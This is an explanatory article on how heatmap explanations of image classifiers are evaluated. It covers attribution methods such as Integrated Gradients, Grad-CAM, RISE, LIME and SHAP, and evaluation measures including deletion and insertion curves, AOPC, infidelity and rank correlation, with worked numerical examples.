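# Measuring the quality of heatmap explanations of image classifiers: fidelity, robustness and stability

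## What does a heatmap explanation claim, and what would make it a good one?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a number for each class it can recognise, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters why a network classified a given photo as a goldfish. A heatmap explanation, also called a saliency map or attribution map, attempts to explain the network's output for a single photo. It gives every pixel, or every small patch of pixels, a number for its importance to that output and shows the numbers as colours on top of the photo, usually with red for the most important. An attribution method is a procedure that produces such a map from a network and an image.

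Every heatmap concerns one output number, called the score. This is usually either a class's logit, which is the raw number the network computes for that class, or its probability, which the network derives from the logits of all classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits because the probability of "goldfish" can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall.

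A heatmap is a claim that some pixels influenced the network's score more than others. Red on the fins means that the goldfish score depended on the fins, whether or not fins are a sensible way to recognise a goldfish. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on a single family of heatmaps, warns that a map can look sharp and still be wrong about the network, while an accurate map can expose a shortcut that nobody wanted the network to take. The review also found that researchers check these maps with many different protocols, which makes the results hard to compare.

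### How the main methods make their maps

The oldest approach uses the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Near any one image, a deep network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixel values, with the gradient supplying the weights. In a weighted sum, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient in a single backward pass through the network and coloured each pixel by the largest gradient magnitude across its colour channels.

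A pixel's slope can differ from its contribution to the score. For example, suppose a toy classifier scores a two-pixel image as 3x₁ + 2x₂. The slopes are 3 and 2, so a gradient map ranks the first pixel higher. But if x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the first pixel contributes 0.3 to the total score of 2.1 and the second contributes 1.8.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measures contributions. It starts from a reference image x′, typically all black, moves in a straight line to the real image x, and averages the gradient along the way:

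IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the toy classifier this gives 0.3 and 1.8, and in general the values add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score. Averaging also fixes a problem with plain gradients. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a value of 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map gives the pixel no credit, even though the score would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of 1 on the first half of the path with the slope of 0 on the second half to get ½, then multiplies by the distance of 2, so the pixel gets the full credit of 1.

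Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into successive stacks of small grids, each grid recording where a learned pattern occurs. The method takes the last stack, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and discards negative values. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells. In a photo of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", but it is too blurry to show whether the cat's stripes or its ears led to the classification.

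Other methods change the image and measure the effect on the network's output, without using its internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photo and recorded the class probability at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many random parts of the image at once. It applies thousands of random masks, records the score for each masked image, and averages the masks, weighted by their scores. A pixel is therefore hot if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

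LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the image and fit a simple formula to the scores. LIME divides the photo into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It hides random subsets of these patches and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and the fitted weights form the heatmap. SHAP uses the same additive formula, but each patch's weight is its Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. This value is the average change in the score when the patch is added to the image, taken over every order in which the patches could be added. Sarpong and Commey's survey of the mathematics behind these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 patches, because the number of subsets doubles with each added patch. KernelSHAP, a common version of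 SHAP, estimates the weights by weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

Vision transformers, which have no stack of convolutional grids, cut the image into patches and compute attention weights, which measure how much each patch draws on every other patch in each layer. The obvious heatmap is the attention itself. A technique called rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers together to trace the flow from the input patches to the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this product doesn't depend on the class being explained, so rollout gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their method makes the map specific to the chosen class by weighting the attention in each layer by gradients and relevance values for that class. Rollout remains in use, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) lists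 noisy maps that ignore the class among its failings.

These methods do not all make the same claim about an image. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they illustrate this with the score x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. With the reference (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ changes along the path. Both answers are correct, but the first explains the change in score from having neither input to having both, while the second explains the effect of adding x₂ when x₁ is already there. A heatmap's claim is therefore incomplete unless its reference is stated.

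### Why looking at the map is not enough

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, sets out why the usual way of judging heatmaps, looking at a few to see whether they make sense, fails. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "bird" and the heatmap colours the bird. The classifier may have relied on the bird, in which case the heatmap is correct, or it may have relied on the branches in the background and the attribution method coloured the bird by mistake. If the heatmap colours the branches instead, either the classifier wrongly relied on them and the heatmap correctly shows this, or the classifier relied on the bird and the heatmap is wrong.

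The two cases in each pair look the same to the viewer. Of the four cases, Dembinsky and colleagues mark only the first, a sound model with a faithful map, as one where someone who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion. The second case is probably the most worrying, because a flawed model and an unfaithful map together produce a reassuring image. In the third, a viewer who rejects odd-looking maps misses a true warning.

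There is no record of what the network really used to check a heatmap against. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, notes that asking for one is contradictory, because if people could extract the true importance of each feature from a network, they would not call it a black box and would not need the explanation. Most tests therefore rely on how the network itself responds, so when the result is bad, the tester cannot tell whether the explanation or the network is at fault. In Rahnama's example, LIME explains a photo of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, by assigning high importance to the patches that cover the bird's body. The tester blanks those patches out, and the network still predicts a bird. The test counts this against LIME, but the fault may lie in how the network reacts to a photo with blanked-out patches.

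Sundararajan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2017. They could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered images, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They instead derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are formal properties that any attribution should have. This largely sidesteps the problem, because a method can satisfy every axiom and still leave a user unsure what a particular map shows.

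Comparing heatmaps with outlines that people have drawn around the objects does not help either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a correct heatmap highlights the road too, so it will score worse when compared with the car's outline. Another of their examples shows how easily a reader can take a map's accuracy for granted. In a photo of several sheep, a standard network also reported a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. That is a good guess, but it assumes that the map is right, which cannot be checked from the map alone.

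### Five things to want from a heatmap

The most important property of a heatmap is fidelity, which is how well it matches what drives the classifier's score. If a network recognises cows by the meadow around them, a faithful heatmap of a cow photo highlights the grass, even if that looks wrong to a person. A map should include everything the network uses and nothing else. If the network uses both the cow's head and the meadow, a map of the head alone is accurate but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues treat accuracy and completeness as one property because they are hard to measure separately in practice. Most tests of fidelity remove pixels and measure how the score changes.

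Stability is how little a heatmap changes under ordinary small changes to the image. If someone re-saves a photo of a cat as a slightly more compressed file, the cat looks the same, the network's score barely changes, and the heatmap should barely change too. But if the compression changed what the network relies on, a faithful heatmap should also change. Rahnama points out that for an image close to the boundary between two classes, an unstable heatmap may reflect instability in the network itself.

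Robustness concerns how much a heatmap changes under the worst small alteration to the image, rather than an ordinary one. Given a photo of a stop sign, someone could search the alterations too faint to see for the one that changes the heatmap most. They may find one that moves the red patch from the sign to the sky while the classifier still answers "stop sign". This can happen even if the heatmap changes little under random noise.

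Run-to-run consistency means that a method produces the same heatmap when the user runs it again on the same image and model. Methods that draw random masks, such as RISE and LIME, can put the hottest spot on a dog's ear the first time and on its snout the second. A plain gradient map involves no randomness, so it is the same every time.

Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person. For example, a heatmap for "school bus" that covers the yellow body of the bus is plausible. Anyone can judge plausibility without access to the network, so it is not evidence of fidelity.

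A useless heatmap can easily score well on one of these properties. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a heatmap that highlights the entire image, which includes every pixel the network used but tells the reader nothing. An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable and consistent. They put fidelity first because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary.

### The same words for different things

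Research papers use these words loosely. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) surveyed the definitions and concluded that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Fidelity is often called "faithfulness", and a widely used framework by Nauta and colleagues calls it "correctness". That framework calls stability "continuity", as do Dembinsky and colleagues, who also use the term for resistance to deliberate manipulation. Chen and colleagues use "robustness" and "sensitivity" for both stability and resistance to manipulation.

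| Meaning | Term used below | Other terms in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The map matches what drives the score | fidelity | faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness |
| The map holds under ordinary small image changes | stability | continuity, robustness, low sensitivity |
| The map holds under the worst small image change | robustness | continuity, stability, low fragility |
| The map comes out the same on a second run | run-to-run consistency | consistency, stability |
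| The map looks reasonable to a person | plausibility | coherence, comprehensibility, localization |

A few of these words can mislead. Rahnama uses "robustness measures" for two kinds of test that look for opposite results. One blanks out the features that an explanation ranks highest, and the score should change a lot if the explanation is good. The other adds a little noise to the image, and a good explanation should hardly change. Calling a method "robust" in Rahnama's sense could therefore mean either. "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues use it for a weakness, the tendency of an explanation to change when the image changes. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property, that a feature receives some credit if changing it alone changes the output.

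Some definitions of "consistency" also require that two networks trained on the same data receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, and a faithful method would then have to explain them differently. From here on, each term has only the meaning given in the table.

The confusion is partly due to the number of measures. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers and kept 362 that introduced a new measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, for all types of explanation, not only heatmaps. They sorted the measures into 41 groups. Fidelity is the most common target, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and 3 more in part. Plausibility is next with 12, and consistency has only 2. Fidelity may have so many measures because it is hard to measure. Dembinsky and colleagues found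 no generally accepted way to do it, and few of the measures come with a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one.

Some of these measures apply to local explanations, which explain one prediction, such as why a particular photo received a high score for "bird". Others apply to global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole data set, such as what it generally relies on to recognise birds. A heatmap is a local explanation, though averaging many heatmaps can give a rough global picture.

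### Comparing two maps by rank

Several of the properties above come down to whether two heatmaps are alike: the maps before and after compression, for instance, or the maps from two runs. The raw numbers are often a poor basis for this, because attribution methods work on different scales. Researchers therefore often compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n pixels or patches in each map by importance, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each one, and computes

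ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Rahnama gives an example with three features whose true importances are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42. One explanation assigns them 0.21, 0.10 and 0.32. Every value is about 0.1 too low, but the order is right, so ρ = 1. Another assigns 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12, which reverses the true order. The rank differences are 0, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1.

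Real comparisons fall in between. Suppose one heatmap of a dog photo ranks five patches in the order head, body, tail, grass, sky, and a second swaps head and body. Those two patches each differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau, a related measure, is based on pairs of patches. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both maps and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

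Both measures would return the same values if the second map had swapped grass and sky instead, although a disagreement over the most important patch surely matters more than one over the least important. In a photo that is mostly background, the order of thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels can determine the result. Some studies therefore count only how many of the top-ranked pixels two maps share, or use a measure of visual similarity. For the same reason, a reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which pixels it includes.

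Even so, rank correlation gives an idea of how much an explanation depends on the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six attribution methods to the same predictions across four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things, as with the two reference points for x₁ × x₂, and some because methods misrepresent the model.

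## How does removing pixels test fidelity?

If a network recognised a goldfish by its fins, hiding the fins should lower the goldfish score more than hiding the water. To check a heatmap, the tester hides the pixels that the heatmap ranks as important and records how far the score falls. Some tests check only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels, while others also check the values it assigns to them.

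### Removing pixels in order

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used an early version of the pixel-removal test, called pixel flipping, to check a new attribution method. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the classifier's score for a class back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron splits the amount it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron receives 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, each pixel holds a share of the score, and a negative share means the pixel counts against the class.

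The test images were handwritten digits whose pixels were either on or off, so removing a pixel meant switching it to the other state. Bach and colleagues flipped pixels one after another and tracked the classifier's score. They ran the test three times, starting with the pixels that had the highest heatmap values, then with those near zero, and then with those that had negative values. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly when high-value pixels are flipped, barely change for near-zero pixels, and rise for negative ones.

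A small example shows what such a curve contains. Divide a photo into four patches, A to D, and suppose that the network's score is

score = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.1C + 0D

where each letter is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is missing. The full photo scores 0.9. If a heatmap ranks the patches A, B, C, D, removing them in that order takes the score to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If another map ranks them in reverse, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Both curves start and end at the same values, because they start with the whole photo and end with nothing. A good ranking shows up only in how early the score falls.

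Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photos. They removed small squares instead of single pixels, most important first, and summarised the curve as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here f is the score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and L is the total number of removals. The formula averages the drop in score over all steps, and the tester averages the result over many images. A higher value is better. In the four-patch example, the order A, B, C, D produces drops of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 0.56. The reverse order gives 0.24, and the average over all possible orders is 0.40. The AOPC also depends on the number of removals. After one removal, the best order has an AOPC of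 only 0.25, so two AOPC values are comparable only if they cover the same number of steps.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with plain gradient maps and with deconvolution, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus that runs the network's operations backwards and discards negative signals. They used 5,040 photos from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. In each photo they replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of the image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The gap between the heatmap methods and replacing squares in a random order was much smaller for the scene photos, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

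The researchers who ran this comparison had also helped to develop LRP, but they argue that the test does not favour it, since the test does not depend on LRP's rule for dividing up the score. Surprisingly, the gradient maps did worse than a random order on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients were not meaningful there because the photos were too unlike its training photos, which came from MIT Places.

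Gradient maps also have a more basic disadvantage in this test, which Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. Pixel flipping favours maps of contributions, whereas a gradient map shows slopes. For the toy classifier 3x₁ + 2x₂ described earlier, a gradient map gets the slopes right but fails the test, because removing the second pixel lowers the score more than removing the first.

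### Deletion and insertion

The most common versions today are the deletion and insertion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed together with RISE. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from the most to the least important, plots the class probability against the fraction removed and measures the area under the curve. A lower area is better. In the four-patch example each step covers a quarter of the image, so the best order scores

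0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30

and the reverse order scores 0.70. A random order averages 0.50.

For insertion, the tester starts from an image with no usable detail and restores the pixels, again from the most to the least important. A larger area is better. In the example, the score climbs from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.70.

That is the same number as for deletion in reverse order, because restoring A, B, C, D produces the same images as removing D, C, B, A, in the opposite sequence. Insertion is therefore a way of removing the least important pixels first. It tests whether the pixels the map ranks highest are enough to keep the score high, whereas removing those pixels first tests whether the score drops sharply without them. The match is exact only if both tests use the same fill for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant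 colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and the choice of fill can change the results considerably.

They applied both tests to four attribution methods on ImageNet photos, using the networks ResNet50 and VGG16. In the table, "sliding square" is the method that hides one part of the photo at a time.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
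|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in every column. This is good evidence that its maps predict how the classifier's output changes when parts of a photo are removed, but the test favors RISE, which builds its maps in much the same way.

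The two scores also favour different styles of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced an attribution method based on HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence, argues that deletion rewards maps that sharply mark a few decisive regions, because the classifier's score then drops at once. Insertion rewards more spread-out maps, which also restore useful secondary detail. When the researchers divided the image into a finer grid, their deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but their insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Their own method did best on deletion, and RISE did best on insertion. They prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photo, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike any photo. This argument is reasonable for the first part of the deletion curve, but by the end of the curve, deletion has also removed the photo.

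### Checking the map's numbers

Ranking tests ignore how large a map's values are. In the four-patch example, the maps (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37) rank the patches in the same order, so both have a deletion score of 0.30. But only the first map is accurate. The second suggests that D matters almost as much as A, although D has no effect on the network's output.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a stricter requirement that they call Sensitivity-n. If the tester removes any n pixels, the values that the map assigns to those pixels must add up to the drop in the score:

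Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without S), for every set S of n pixels

Here φᵢ is the map's value for pixel i. The map (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) meets this requirement for every n. Removing A and C, for instance, lowers the score by 0.6, which is 0.5 + 0.1.

Sensitivity-n is much harder to satisfy for real networks. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 because it removes one pixel at a time and records the drop. Integrated Gradients satisfies the requirement when n is the total number of pixels, because its values add up to the full drop. But Ancona and colleagues proved that five methods, including these two and LRP, cannot satisfy it for all n unless the network behaves like a simple weighted sum. A map has too few values to predict the result of every removal, since even four patches give 15 different sets to remove and only four values.

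They therefore measured how close each method comes. For a given n, they removed 100 random sets of n pixels from an image and calculated the Pearson correlation between the drops in the score and the sums of the map's values for the removed pixels. They repeated this for a thousand images per data set and for sets of up to about 80% of the pixels. Occlusion did best for very small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients was often better for larger sets.

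Ancona and colleagues show the difference with an image of a digit that the network recognised as a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in the order given by each map, occlusion's order lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients did better. A single pixel in the empty centre hardly affects the score, but many together do, so both maps captured something true about the network.

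Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the same idea into a single number, usually called faithfulness correlation. The tester fixes the size of the sets, draws random sets S of that size and computes

faithfulness = corr_S ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced by the fill) )

The result is 1 if the drops are exactly proportional to the predictions, apart from a constant offset. Bhatt and colleagues caution that the estimate may be inaccurate because the tester can only try a small sample of the possible sets.

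Correlation can also be high for a map that barely distinguishes between patches. In the four-patch example, the nearly flat map (0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37) reaches a correlation of 0.96, because correlation ignores the overall level and scale of the values. The map scores well because it gives A the highest value and puts the other patches in the right order.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced correlation with the squared error, which is easier to minimise and penalises wrong amounts as well as wrong proportions. They call the result infidelity:

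INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Iᵀφ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

I is a change that the tester subtracts from the image, drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The product Iᵀφ multiplies the change in each pixel by the map's value for that pixel and adds up the results, which gives the drop that the map predicts. The other part is the actual drop. E_I is the average over all changes. A lower score is better.

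Computing infidelity for the four patches means removing each patch once. The correct map predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The nearly flat map is off by 0.10 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.28 for C and 0.37 for D, so its infidelity, the average of the squared errors, is about 0.065. The two maps have the same deletion score.

But a good map can also have high infidelity just because of its units. Many programs rescale heatmaps for display so that the highest value is 1. That turns the correct map into (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0). This map still shows the right proportions, but its infidelity is 0.075, worse than that of the nearly flat map. Infidelity only makes sense for values on the same scale as the score. Yeh and colleagues evaluate maps of slopes separately from maps of contributions because the two have different units.

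The result depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. Yeh and colleagues proved that different distributions of I have different ideal maps. The ideal map is the gradient for tiny changes to single pixels, the occlusion map for setting one pixel at a time to zero, and the Shapley values for zeroing a certain mixture of pixel sets of all sizes. In the last two cases, the map's slopes must first be multiplied by the pixel values. Infidelity therefore can't be used to decide which attribution method is best in general, only which one best predicts the effect of a particular kind of change.

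In their experiments on photos, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares. On ImageNet, infidelity was 0.25 for gradient maps (multiplied by the pixel values), 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for a map of their own. The low score is not surprising, because they had derived that map by minimising infidelity for this kind of removal. When they changed the test to the mixture of sets that defines the Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

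### Pixels that depend on each other

The four-patch score is a sum, so each patch's contribution is the same whatever else is in the photo. For any such sum, the deletion and insertion scores of every ranking add up to the same total, here 1.0, so one of them is redundant. In real networks, the parts of an image interact, so each test can miss something the other catches.

Suppose a photo shows a dog against grass and sky, and a network gives it a dog score of 0.9 if the head or the body is visible and 0.1 if neither is. One heatmap ranks the head and body at the top, while another ranks the body below the grass. A second network, by contrast, gives 0.9 only if both the head and the body are visible.

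| | Head, body, grass, sky | Head, grass, body, sky |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough: deletion | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Either part is enough: insertion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both parts are necessary: deletion | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both parts are necessary: insertion | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When either part is enough on its own, insertion does not detect that the map missed the body, because the classifier's score is already high once the head is restored. Deletion misses the same error when both parts are necessary, since removing the head is enough to make the score collapse. It therefore makes sense to report the insertion and deletion scores separately.

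Redundancy can be even more misleading for infidelity. If the head or the body alone is enough, removing any single patch changes nothing. A blank map predicts this and gets an infidelity of 0, while a map that splits the credit between them, (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0), gets 0.08. If the tester removes the whole photo instead, the split map gets 0 and the blank map gets 0.64.

Two tests can rank the same maps in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed an example with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. A map with these values has an infidelity of 0 for single removals. But the third and fourth features are largely redundant with each other, so removing both lowers the score by 19, while removing the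 first and second lowers it by only 14. A test that removes the two highest-ranked features therefore ranks the map (2, 1, 4, 3) higher, even though its infidelity is 28.

Neither test is wrong here. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify which changes to the input should count, and that this has to depend on the explanation's intended use. Single removals suit someone who wants to know whether one blemish on a photo changed a diagnosis, while someone who wants to know whether the network could classify the image without its background needs to remove the whole background at once.

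### The size and shape of what is removed

Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so removing a single pixel from a photo destroys very little information. Yeh and colleagues therefore removed squares. The size of the squares affects the result. Ancona and colleagues made heatmaps of one photo by covering it with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. Because size has this effect, a test that removes large squares can disagree with one that removes single pixels.

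The shape of the removed area can matter more than its content. Wang and Wang masked ImageNet photos pixel by pixel for the network VGG16 and found that, at first, removing random pixels lowered the score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this would make random noise a better explanation of the network than Grad-CAM. Gradient maps and deconvolution also beat Grad-CAM. Like random noise, they pick out scattered pixels, whereas Grad-CAM marks a connected area.

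To separate the effect of scattering from the effect of location, Wang and Wang masked a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, for example 9,000 of the top 12,000. The score fell faster than when they masked pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or in a completely random order. Grad-CAM had therefore found an area that mattered, but the plain test didn't show this because scattered holes disturb the network more than one connected hole. Part of the reason is that photos full of isolated black dots are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the network on altered photos is one attempt to remove this effect, but it causes other problems.

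A fair comparison should therefore remove regions of the same size and shape for every method. The chosen size can still favor some methods, because larger squares blur the detail of fine-grained maps, while single pixels put coarse maps at a disadvantage. Testing several sizes shows whether the ranking of methods depends on region size.

### Logits, probabilities and confident networks

The heatmap sometimes explains a different output from the one the test measures. Sarpong and Commey define the explained score as the logit, while Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability in their deletion and insertion curves. The difference matters because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes as the logit changes.

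For example, suppose a network has two classes and the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat" is −2 + 6A + 3B + C. With all patches present, the difference is 8, which gives a dog probability of 0.9997. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.119, and removing B lowers it by only 0.006. By this measure, B seems about a twentieth as important as A, although it contributes half as much to the logit difference. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.731, far more than the two separate drops combined. The patches do not interact in the logit difference, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from converting it to a probability. A map that is exactly right about the logit difference would therefore do badly in an infidelity test on probabilities.

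Probabilities also depend on the logits of competing classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits. The problem is worse with accuracy, which some studies track instead of the score. Wang and Wang show that even in a linear model, removing the pixel that contributes most to the correct class may not reduce accuracy fastest, because the same pixel may support a competing class just as strongly. For example, if the yellow of a school bus also supports "taxi", the classifier may still rank "school bus" first after the yellow is removed.

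Comparing maps from different networks is harder still, because some networks are more confident than others. A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. A common way to correct an overconfident network is to divide all its logits by a constant. This changes neither its decisions nor the relative importance of the patches. Yet in the dog and cat example, with the best possible order, dividing the logits by 2 worsens the deletion score from 0.46 to 0.50 and the insertion score from 0.89 to 0.86.

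In this example, rescaling each curve to run from 1 for the full photo to 0 for the empty one doesn't solve the problem. It reverses the two networks' ranking on deletion, with a rescaled area of 0.38 for the original network and 0.33 for the corrected one. Rescaled curves of the logit avoid the problem and give an area of 0.25 for both networks.

In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, and they attribute this to ResNet50 being the better classifier. Their table shows better insertion scores for ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. VGG16 would produce both patterns if its probabilities were generally lower on damaged photos, whatever the quality of the maps.

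Adjusting for confidence does not make networks fully comparable, because the network's own quality also affects the result. Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and found that the AOPC of its heatmaps rose and fell with its performance during training, even though the attribution method stayed the same. They saw this as a possible way to assess a network without labelled images, but it also means that a higher AOPC on one network than on another is weak evidence for better heatmaps. It is much safer to compare several methods on the same network and photos, with a random order as a reference.

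## Does the fill for removed pixels decide the result?

Every pixel in a digital photo must have some value, so testers remove a patch by replacing it with something else, such as black, grey, blur or noise. This replacement is the fill, which many papers call the baseline, and it can determine which patch looks important.

Suppose a network scores an image of two patches as 2a + b, where a and b are the brightness of the patches, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In one image, a = 0.6 and b = 1.0. With black fill, removing the first patch lowers the score by 1.2 and removing the second lowers it by 1.0, so the first patch matters more. With medium grey fill (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second patch matters more.

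Both results are correct, because the first compares each patch with black and the second with grey. Integrated Gradients gives 1.2 and 1.0 if its reference image is black, and 0.2 and 0.5 if it is grey. Each map therefore gets the better deletion score only when the test fills removed pixels with that map's reference colour. Many attribution methods also have a built-in fill. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a catalogue of such methods, occlusion and RISE set hidden pixels to zero, while others draw replacements from a generative model.

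### Missing evidence or a strange image

Deep networks add a second problem. If the score for "flatworm" falls after the tester blacks out part of a photo, the network may have lost evidence of a flatworm, or it may be reacting to the black squares, which make the photo out-of-distribution (unlike the photos the network was trained on).

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this second effect missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photos and recorded how the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, changed. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This makes some sense, because a photo full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The shift occurred even when they removed the least conspicuous parts of the photo first. Once a quarter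 of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. Other solid colours and randomly coloured pixels had a similar effect.

This bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four maps on a ResNet-50: its own LIME map, one from a separately trained ResNet-50, one from a vision transformer, and a random map. Blacking out the highest-ranked squares changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four. The bias also affects LIME maps, because LIME makes them by hiding patches. When they made LIME maps of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the maps agreed on the most important patches hardly more than random maps would.

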